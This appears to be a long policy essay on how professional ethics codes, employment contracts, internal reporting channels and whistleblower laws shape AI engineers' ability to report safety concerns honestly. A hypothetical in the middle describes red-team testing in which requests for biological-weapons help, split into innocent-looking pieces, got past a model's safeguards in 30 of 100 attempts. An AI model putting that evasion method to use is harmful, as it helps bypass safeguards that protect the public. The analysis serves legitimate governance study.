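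The case closest to a misleading submission on AI policy is NSPE's *Public Welfare*, from 1976. A state pollution authority gave a manufacturer 60 days to apply for a permit to discharge waste into a body of water. The company hired a consultant, Engineer Doe, to show that the water would still meet the state's standards. Doe concluded that it would not, and that fixing the problem would be very costly. After hearing this, the company paid Doe in full, ended the contract and told Doe not to write a report. The authority then held a public hearing, where the company presented data to support its claim that its discharge met the standards.

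The Board ruled that Doe had to report the findings to the authority. It accepted the company's right to end the contract, but the duty to report arose because the company had told Doe to write nothing and then presented contrary evidence at the hearing. The Board presumed that water quality below the legal minimum would harm public health, and held that Doe would be acting unprofessionally by staying silent. It rejected the objection about confidentiality because warning the authority of a danger would not disclose the client's technical processes or business affairs.

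That last step may not carry over to AI. A company could plausibly argue that its safety test results do reveal technical processes, since they show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. The Board could also measure the danger against a legal standard for water quality, while many AI risks have no legal standard. The ruling has also lost some formal weight, because the clauses that the Board applied to Doe no longer exist in that form, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid. But the Board keeps returning to the Doe case, and in a recent opinion on clients who refuse to pay for protective measures, it calls the case a foundation for later ones.

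Two newer opinions address how far the duty extends when officials hear the warning and go ahead anyway. In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2021), a water commission wanted to save money by drawing its supply from a local river. Its chief engineer and an outside consultant advised it to wait for better treatment, because old pipes could otherwise leach lead into the water. The consultant reported that the necessary work would take three years, but the commission voted to switch at once. The Board held that both engineers had to raise their concerns formally with the commission and report them in writing to the state regulator, whether or not the commission agreed. Each had an independent obligation, so neither could leave the report to the other.

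NSPE's *Professional Responsibility if Appropriate Authority Fails to Act* continues the case. The consultant wrote to the regulator, the commission removed the consultant's firm from the project, and its new advisers found too little information to predict how severe any risk would be. The regulator then approved the switch and allowed five years to improve the treatment. This time the Board held that the consultant had done enough. It advised the consultant to consider whether another engineer might reasonably judge the risk differently. It added that any further step, such as going to the public, would be the consultant's personal choice as a citizen and should have the employer's "full knowledge and concurrence".

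This limit is sensible where a competent regulator has looked at the evidence and disagreed, because a duty to fight until one wins would have no end. It is less sensible where the regulator lacks the staff to judge the evidence or has no power over the product, as is common in AI. The Board's insistence on the employer's agreement is also hard to reconcile with its statement in the next paragraph that nothing in the opinion should constrain a whistleblower when public safety is at risk.

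### Signing a response that leaves out a bad result

Suppose a government department is consulting on whether AI companies should have to test their safeguards before each release. One company's draft response says that its safeguards blocked 98% of requests for help with biological weapons in a test, and concludes that compulsory tests are unnecessary. The engineer who ran that test also ran a second one, in which testers split each request into innocent-looking pieces and the safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attempts. The draft omits this result, and the policy team asks the engineer to sign it as technical lead.

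Clause 4.02 of the Software Engineering Code gives the engineer the simplest reason to refuse. It allows engineers to endorse only documents they agree with, so the engineer does not have to prove that the draft is dishonest. Clauses 1.06 and 6.07 concern dishonesty, and the draft breaches both if a reader would take 98% as a fair summary of how well the safeguards work. Section 1.3 of the ACM code leads to the same result, because it requires members to fully disclose a system's limitations to appropriate parties and prohibits deliberately misleading claims. IEEE's requirement to be realistic "based on available data" is vaguer, but the available data include both tests.

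The most relevant clauses are in NSPE's code. Clause II.3.a calls for professional reports and statements to include all relevant information and the date when it was current, and III.3.a prohibits omitting a material fact. In the 2007 case *Sustainable Development*, an environmental engineer told a developer that a planned block of flats could threaten a protected bird, but left this out of the written report for the public authority. The Board found the omission unethical even though the engineer had told the client. Sincere confidence in the overall conclusion does not excuse an omission either. In NSPE's *Engineer's Duty To Report Data Relating to Research* (1985), a graduate student left out a few ambiguous results for fear that they would distract from a sound finding. The Board ruled against the student because later researchers would assume that nothing contradicted the finding.

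The policy team might object that the second test was informal and proved little, but 30 failures in 100 planned attempts are measured results, and the engineer who ran the attempts is the right person to report them. The Board has accepted a similar objection in a case where the engineer was guessing. That engineer was hired to inspect the pavement of a bridge and noticed a possible defect in a wall, near where a police car had crashed through and killed the officer driving it. The client asked for the defect to be left out of the final report. The Board agreed with the client because the engineer had made only a visual inspection, apparently had no structural expertise, and had already passed the concern on. The engineer still had to make sure that the agency followed it up.

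A better answer would be that the company has since fixed the weakness. The result would then no longer describe the current safeguards, but it would still belong in the response, because the department is asking whether testing works, and a test that led to a repair is evidence that it does.

None of this entitles the engineer to send the department the raw results, which might help an attacker. The engineer could instead propose a sentence saying that a second test found a serious weakness and that the details are available in confidence. If the company rejects the sentence, the engineer can refuse to sign without disclosing anything.

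The company might then have a lobbyist sign the response. The engineer is no longer deceiving anybody, but is now in much the same position as Doe, whose client gave an authority favourable data without Doe's unfavourable finding. A weakness that helps people make biological weapons plainly concerns public safety, so under the NSPE code the engineer would have a strong case for telling the authority that the response is incomplete. The case would be weak if the safeguards had only failed to block rude jokes. The Software Engineering Code requires the engineer to raise a significant violation with the people involved (6.12). If that is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous, the engineer must report the violation to the authorities instead (6.13). The code does not say what to do when managers hear the concern and change nothing, but 1.04 still requires the engineer to disclose the danger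 itself.

The codes also apply to managers. Under the Software Engineering Code, a manager may not ask an engineer to violate it (5.11) or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project (5.12). The request to sign may therefore violate the code if the head of the policy team is a software engineer, but the head is quite likely a lawyer, to whom the code does not apply.

### Why the codes bind weakly

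An engineer can ignore these codes and go on working in AI. Nobody needs a licence to train or test a model, so no official body can take away the right to do it. By contrast, McLaughlin (2014) points out in *As Times Change, Code Stands as Constant Guide* that the law often requires licensed engineers to practise ethically, and NSPE notes that state registration boards can adopt binding rules of conduct.

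Membership of ACM and IEEE is voluntary, and their sanctions mostly concern membership. IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes penalties that range from educational measures to suspension or termination of membership. ACM can also issue a letter of admonishment or ban someone from its conferences and publications. An employer can take away an engineer's salary and perhaps a large shareholding, so an engineer who considered only penalties would always side with the employer.

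ACM's procedure also makes discipline unlikely. Under the ACM enforcement policy as it stood in 2022, a complaint must normally arrive within 180 days and must concern a member, which rules out complaints against a company. Officers may decline any complaint, for instance when another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, as an employer usually would. If a case reaches the full Council, three-fourths of all its members must vote for a penalty. The proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often ACM acts. Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of the 2018 code, told Xconomy that discipline had been rare under the previous code (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018).

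This undermines one of the original reasons for having codes. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about ACM's earlier code, explain that professions used codes and review boards to persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. That argument depends on deterring misconduct, and codes deter little of it when few people fear the penalty.

The best defence of the codes is that, even without penalties, they give engineers a shared rule to cite when they refuse a request. A policy team can treat a personal refusal to sign the consultation response as one engineer being difficult and look for someone more willing, but the next engineer is supposed to follow clause 4.02 of the Software Engineering Code as well. The Code was written with this use in mind, and says that it defines what is improper to ask of engineers and that individuals and whole teams can appeal to it. It also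 tells engineers to inform employers of their commitment to it (6.09), which is much easier in the first week of a job than during an argument. The defence only works if colleagues know the code and expect one another to keep it. A team that agreed beforehand that nobody would sign an incomplete technical statement would get most of the benefit without ACM's involvement.

Recent guidance has not filled the gap, because it mostly concerns engineers who use AI, not those who build it. The newsletter FL PE Matters (2025) announced five new opinions from NSPE's Board that September. One concerns whether an engineer who used AI drafting tools had reviewed the design properly and should have told the client. In Brazil, *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) calls on the councils that regulate engineers to help produce codes of conduct for AI, but it too focuses on engineers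 who use AI. IEEE planned its first Ethics Week for September 2026, with AI and public policy on the programme, but IEEE SSIT's *Announcing the Inaugural IEEE Ethics Week* (2026) describes talks, videos and local events, not new rules.

### Would a licence help?

Licensing would give engineers more leverage over their employers. NSPE's clause III.2.b bars engineers from signing or sealing plans that fall short of engineering standards, and requires them to notify the authorities and withdraw if the client insists. If the law required a licensed engineer to sign safety reports, a company whose engineer refused to sign a substandard one could not simply find someone else, because anyone who signed it would risk their licence. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that professional codes work best when regulators take part.

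One objection to licensing is that a licence certifies knowledge of accepted standards, and AI safety has few of them. A bridge engineer can check a design against established load tables, but nobody has an equivalent for how a model will behave in a year. An exam set today might test methods that the field will soon abandon. Professions have also used their codes to protect themselves. NSPE's code prohibited competitive bidding until a US court ordered the society to withdraw the rule because it violated antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled on the matter in 1978. Large AI companies could afford a licensing scheme much more easily than small ones, and might welcome it for that reason.

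A narrower licence would avoid some of these problems. The law could let anyone build models and license only the people who sign technical statements to the government. They would need settled standards only for reporting test results honestly, not for making a model safe, and NSPE's clause II.3.a already comes close to such a standard. The company would still choose its signatory and could choose someone who did not know about the second test. The rules would therefore have to give the signatory access to every relevant result and make it an offence to hide one.

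## Company contracts, speech rules and internal reporting channels

Engineers at AI companies have far more to fear from their employers than from professional societies, and they sign agreements that limit what they may say. In return, several companies promise to listen to concerns raised through internal channels, such as hotlines and compliance teams, and not to punish anyone who uses them.

### How pay and contracts keep staff quiet

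A new employee normally signs a confidentiality agreement before starting work. It covers information that is not public, such as test results and plans for unreleased models, and it still applies after the employee leaves. The engineer who takes the aide's call has to consider the agreement before answering, since even the length of a test round may well be confidential. The agreement doesn't stop the engineer from calling the company reckless, as long as the evidence is public.

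A non-disparagement agreement also takes away that freedom, because it forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism rests on public facts. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed one when she left and later published a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, at a cost of $50,000 per breach. According to the institute, Meta argues in its defence that she signed voluntarily and must keep her word.

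Equity, meaning shares or similar claims on a company's value, gives the employer more leverage. Employees usually earn it in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. Even if the company never makes a threat, the engineer knows that being dismissed after one year would mean losing $3 million.

Vested equity may not be safe even though the employee has already earned it, because shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale and lets the holder take part. A former employee who cannot sell may own shares worth over a million dollars but lack the cash to pay a lawyer.

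In the United States, most of these engineers also work at will, so the company may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. This makes retaliation hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Tech Policy Press argues that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. That is right about the effect on colleagues, but the same lack of evidence would also make it hard for an innocent employer to clear itself.

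### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been using vested equity to keep departing employees silent. Its separation letter, obtained by Vox and quoted by the blogger Hasnain, gave them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, the company's form of equity. The exit agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also barred them from admitting that the agreement existed, as Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* notes, so people who had signed could not warn colleagues who had not yet left. Some staff had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

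Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI for two years on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement not to criticise the company. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 May, Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he said he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing to sign did not free him to reveal secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day.

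If the equity was worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of the family's wealth, the family had about $2 million in total and would have been left with about $300,000 without it. If the equity was worth $2 million, the family had about $2.35 million and would have been left with about $350,000.

Kokotajlo could not know whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. If he put the chance at 10%, his expected loss was 10% of the equity, or $170,000 to $200,000. But that figure understates the harm of losing nearly all of one's savings. Economists often account for this by assuming that people care about proportional changes in wealth, so that going from $2 million to $1 million is as bad as going from $1 million to $500,000. Under that assumption, a 10% chance of keeping only 15% of one's wealth is as bad as keeping 83% (0.15^0.1) for certain. The family should therefore have been willing to pay about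 17% of its wealth, or $350,000 to $410,000, to remove the risk. At a 50% chance, it should have been willing to pay 61%, or $1.2 million to $1.4 million.

Such a threat can therefore silence people even if the company will probably never act on it. It also puts the most pressure on staff who are not yet rich. A founder worth $200 million would lose 1% of their wealth by refusing to sign, while Kokotajlo stood to lose 85% of his. Many people who signed may have had children, debts or no other savings, so signing does not show that they cared less about safety.

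Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. OpenAI may well never have taken back equity, but that is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because a company has no reason to cancel the equity of people who sign. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

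Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. Business Insider describes documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company nearly arbitrary power over employees' equity. Vox reported that this included the power to stop former staff from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Although a signature does not prove that an executive read every clause, it shows that the terms came from the top of the company and not from an overzealous administrator.

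OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Some exit agreements can be defended, since a company may reasonably pay extra for a quiet departure and an employee may reasonably take the money. But OpenAI's agreement threatened pay that people had already earned, which an employment lawyer told Vox was "egregious and unusual". The reversal was also only a company's promise. Bullock and Arnold point out that it did not change the law, so another developer could offer similar terms, and that fear of a lawsuit can deter people from breaking even an agreement that a court would refuse to enforce.

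### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
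- They would set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not comment.

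Companies have since made their largest changes on non-disparagement. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had the same kind of clause. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing the clause since 1 June and would not enforce it against people who had already signed. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes a score out of 10 for whether a company states that no such agreement can prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic and Google each scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0.

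Several companies also have anonymous hotlines, but these reach only the company's own staff, whereas under the letter's proposal they would also reach regulators and an independent body. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company has adopted a culture of open criticism. Companies have, unsurprisingly, made the least progress on the fourth principle, because it would require them to tolerate the publication of their secrets whenever an employee decides that the other routes have failed. OpenAI still prohibits revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures protected by law. Its policy mentions protection for going to the press only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law provides it in limited circumstances. Google scored full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, but it has not published the policy on which that score was based.

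### Review of papers and public statements

Most AI companies also typically require their engineers and researchers to get approval before they publish papers or blog posts, give talks or do interviews about their work. Trade secrets and security are concerns here too. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) treat publication itself as a source of risk and suggest that a board with safety expertise could review it.

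Research review becomes a governance problem when the reviewer also considers whether a result suits the company. In 2025 WIRED reported such a complaint from OpenAI's economic research team. Four people told the magazine anonymously that the company had grown more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings, including some about the jobs AI might replace. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the report, which says that the change contributed to at least two departures, including Tom Cunningham's. In a parting message that September, Cunningham wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and working as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Cunningham now works at METR, the evaluation organisation.

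Kwon replied in an internal message, which eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* also covers. He argued that OpenAI had to act as a responsible leader in AI, and so should build solutions as well as point out problems. As a company, OpenAI may spend its research budget as it likes and reject weak papers. But Kwon's argument better supports publishing a finding about job losses with a proposed remedy than withholding the finding.

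Selective publication can mislead officials even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a team completes 20 studies, and 10 find that AI helps workers and 10 that it harms them. If the company publishes all the favourable studies and two of the others, 10 of the 12 published, or 83%, will be favourable. A labour ministry that reads all 12 carefully will still get the wrong impression. The company could avoid this by letting researchers announce each study before anyone knows the result. It could still remove secrets and delay dangerous details, but outsiders could tell if a study was never published.

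An engineer who wants to speak to an official may face the same kind of review. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, but it also says that staff are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, including Congress, without notifying the company first. It is unclear which rule applies to the engineer who tells the aide how long the tests took, because correcting a wrong estimate is advice and may not count as reporting a concern. The engineer could avoid the problem by asking the company to approve the figure, since a company that believes its own position should have little objection to an accurate number.

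### Where an internal concern goes

OpenAI published a revised reporting policy in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Google DeepMind has not published a policy, so outsiders have to rely on Google's Code of Conduct and the company's answers to a survey.

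| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents and contractors | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Employees and the extended workforce |
| Who receives a safety concern | Colleagues and managers at first, then Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the concern is about that officer | Recipients named in the Code of Conduct |
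| Who examines it | Compliance and subject experts, who may involve senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer takes charge of reports | Google has described this only in its survey answers |
| What the company promises | No retaliation, and notice when the review ends | No retaliation, and internal and external checks on whether the company follows the policy | No retaliation |

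The engineer from the consultation example, whose split-up requests got past the safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, might worry that the company is about to release the model without a fix. At OpenAI, the engineer would first raise this in the usual pre-launch discussions. If that failed, the engineer could go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, where staff can exchange messages with someone who reports anonymously.

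How OpenAI handles a report depends heavily on whether the company classifies it as misconduct or as one of the "AI Safety Concerns" that its policy treats separately (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct includes intentional violations of the company's safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges a misconduct report, normally within two business days, then assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. It provides an update within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, including retaliation, the company may check in again with the person who complained 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

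Those deadlines don't apply to safety concerns, and under the policy the review is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. According to the policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The reviewers may conclude that the matter is a business decision being made by the right people, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. So if the launch team knew about the 30 failures and decided to go ahead anyway, the review could end there.

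This is defensible, because engineers often disagree about risk and a company could not function if every lost argument led to an investigation. The epidemic example showed how one engineer can be confident and still be the outlier. But safety engineers often worry most about whether a decision was right, and the process offers them at most another hearing on that question. An engineer with evidence that somebody deliberately broke a safety rule should therefore say so explicitly, because that is the kind of report OpenAI has promised to investigate.

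At Anthropic, the same engineer would have to connect the failures to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of wrongdoing when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared. The engineer could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting system, and the report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. That officer knows the rules better than almost anyone, but may also have helped make the decision the engineer objects to. To address this, Anthropic sends reports about the officer's own conduct to the president, who is also part of management.

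Google DeepMind's staff may have a good whistleblowing procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Google gave details of its investigations and timetables in the survey. But without the text of the policy, a job applicant or a regulator cannot compare what Google promises with what it does.

### How outside groups rate the policies

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), is a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's new 13-page policy. It relies mainly on the EU Whistleblowing Directive and the principles for internal reporting systems from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the three-page 2024 policy, and it found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical.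 It called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer and praised the larger role of the Compliance team, the separate category for safety concerns, and the new deadlines. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI, but they may not account for all the changes, because the company said that a revision was already under way.

AIWI still found large gaps. OpenAI does not say that its promise not to retaliate is legally binding beyond what the law already requires, and a standard at-will contract may override that promise. OpenAI also offers no appeal and publishes no data on how the system performs. Outside the EU, it does not promise to ask for consent before sharing details that could identify the person who reported. AIWI also found no explicit commitment to several things that California's SB 53 requires of internal channels, such as monthly updates to the person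 who reported.

The Future of Life Institute scores companies' policies on 29 criteria in five groups: access to reporting channels, protection from retaliation, the investigation process, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The criteria come mainly from the EU directive, guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce and ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. A company can earn up to 10 points on each criterion. In July 2026 Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Every company scored 0 for measuring whether its system works.

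The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group scores, so a full mark on this criterion would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. But OpenAI also received full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although it sets deadlines only for reports of misconduct, and correcting that mark would lower its score.

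Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret, because the Future of Life Institute gives a company 0 on any criterion for which it has no information. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 1.54 in the summer of 2025, and the institute gave Google 4.9 that winter. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress (Fortune, 2025). Much of the increase may therefore reflect what Google disclosed rather than a change in how it treats its staff.

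One criterion directly relevant to honest policy input is whether a company protects staff who report that it has deceived regulators, outside evaluators or the public, or has suppressed safety results. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10, and OpenAI scored 2. An engineer who objects to leaving a bad test result out of a consultation response would therefore find clearer written protection at Meta than at OpenAI. But Meta also took action against Wynn-Williams, which is a good reason to look at a company's record as well as its policy.

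### Can a company's lawyers be neutral?

Many companies send employees' reports of concerns to their legal department. Critics object that its lawyers cannot be neutral about complaints against the company because they work for it. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government and must act in the company's best interest. A lawyer who hears an engineer's concern may later defend the company against that engineer. The company may also be able to withhold the record of its investigation from the engineer by claiming legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential.

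Companies have reasonable grounds for sending engineers' internal reports to company lawyers. A lawyer's client is the company, not the executive who caused the problem, and a company usually benefits from learning about a danger early. Lawyers also know which incidents the company must report by law. This arrangement works well when the report concerns a rogue manager or an honest mistake, but badly when the company's leaders have already decided to take the risk or when the engineer alleges retaliation.

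The available figures suggest that people who report internally take a real risk, but they don't show how large it is. AIWI cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those who suffered documented retaliation. These percentages describe different groups, so they can't be combined to give a reliable comparison of retaliation rates. If they described the same group, internal reporters would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of the others (95/75 divided by 5/25 is 6.3). Employers also cannot easily punish people who reported to the SEC without being identified. The figures support taking independent legal advice before making a serious report, but they don't show that every internal channel is unsafe.

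OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism by putting its Compliance team in charge. But staff can still report misconduct to Legal, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal and the executives. Investigators also discuss their findings with partners such as HR and agree on the outcome with a manager, rather than deciding it alone.

Alternatively, a company could let staff report directly to a board committee, which has authority over the executives and can tell them to delay a release. But Schuett and colleagues observe that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. An engineer's report would give directors a second source, though they would need technical help to judge it.

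Schuett and colleagues also consider an ethics board that would receive reports, raise them with the directors and advise the whistleblower on getting legal help or going to the press or a government agency. Because the board would belong to the company or have a contract with it, an engineer could discuss secrets with it more freely than with an outsider. They think it could work only if it were independent of management, staff knew and trusted it, and at least one member had relevant experience. They call the idea very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse, because an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to act. An engineer might take the risk of reporting and get sympathy but no action.

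An outside ombudsman, an independent person who receives complaints, would be better placed to keep the engineer's name from the company, but would probably know less about AI and have no power over a release. Because the company would pay the ombudsman, the contract should make it difficult to dismiss one who reports unwelcome findings. A hotline run by an outside firm is a much weaker safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 10 for having an outsourced channel, but employees at both companies still receive the reports. The most convincing arrangement would combine the designs, with an ombudsman receiving the report and protecting the engineer's identity, technical experts from outside the project examining it, and a board committee making the decision.

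### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the board

Even a direct route to the board may not protect an employee who uses it. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it accused of leaking information. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

Aschenbrenner gave a different account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company's HR department formally warned him for it. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared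 with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that such sharing was normal at the company.

OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

The two accounts agree that Aschenbrenner went to the board, and he does not deny sharing a document outside the company, but they disagree about why he lost his job. If other people who shared similar documents kept their jobs, his memo to the board probably mattered, whereas the company's explanation would look much stronger if OpenAI dismissed them too. If the HR warning happened as Aschenbrenner describes, OpenAI punished an employee for telling directors about a security problem, whatever the reason for his later dismissal. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police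 themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves.

Under OpenAI's current policy, Compliance may pass a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found no way for a dissatisfied employee to take it there directly. An engineer who emailed a director today would have the company's general promise not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but the policy does not list that route. A company could make this safer by giving employees a written right to contact the committee and requiring the committee's approval before dismissing anyone who had used that right in the past year. The Future of Life Institute makes a more modest request, that companies watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation closes, but none of the nine companies in its 2026 index scored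 any points for this.

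## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves out

If a company breaks its promise not to retaliate against an employee for reporting a concern, the employee can usually win in court only if a law protects that report. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. As Tech Policy Press explains, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the laws for private industry mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

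Two California statutes matter most to AI engineers. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. SB 53, signed in September 2025, adds protection for some staff of frontier developers. Congress is considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply nationwide. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 now covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

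Whether each of these protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what it is about, who receives it and the grounds for making it. The table draws on SB 53's whistleblower section as FindLaw reproduces it, Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), the directive, and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill as introduced.

| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | EU directive, for the AI Act | Federal bill |
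|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| About what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of any federal, state or local law | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
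| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A government agency, a superior, a colleague with power to investigate, or a public body holding a hearing or inquiry | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | A regulator, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to act |
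| Grounds needed | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending |

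Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

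The EU opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act before it extended whistleblower protection to those reports. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office launched an online tool through which insiders can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The EU Whistleblower Directive did not extend to such breaches until 2 August 2026. Until then, people who used the tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell under another EU law that the directive already covered.

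### Who may report

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Others have very likely passed the threshold since.

It is unclear who at an AI company counts as a "covered employee". The Institute for Law & AI points out that the term could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. It could also mean only the few members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. An engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities probably qualifies under either reading, but one who builds the data pipeline and notices something alarming may not.

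Neither California statute covers contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. The first version of SB 53 would have protected contractors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed that protection and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

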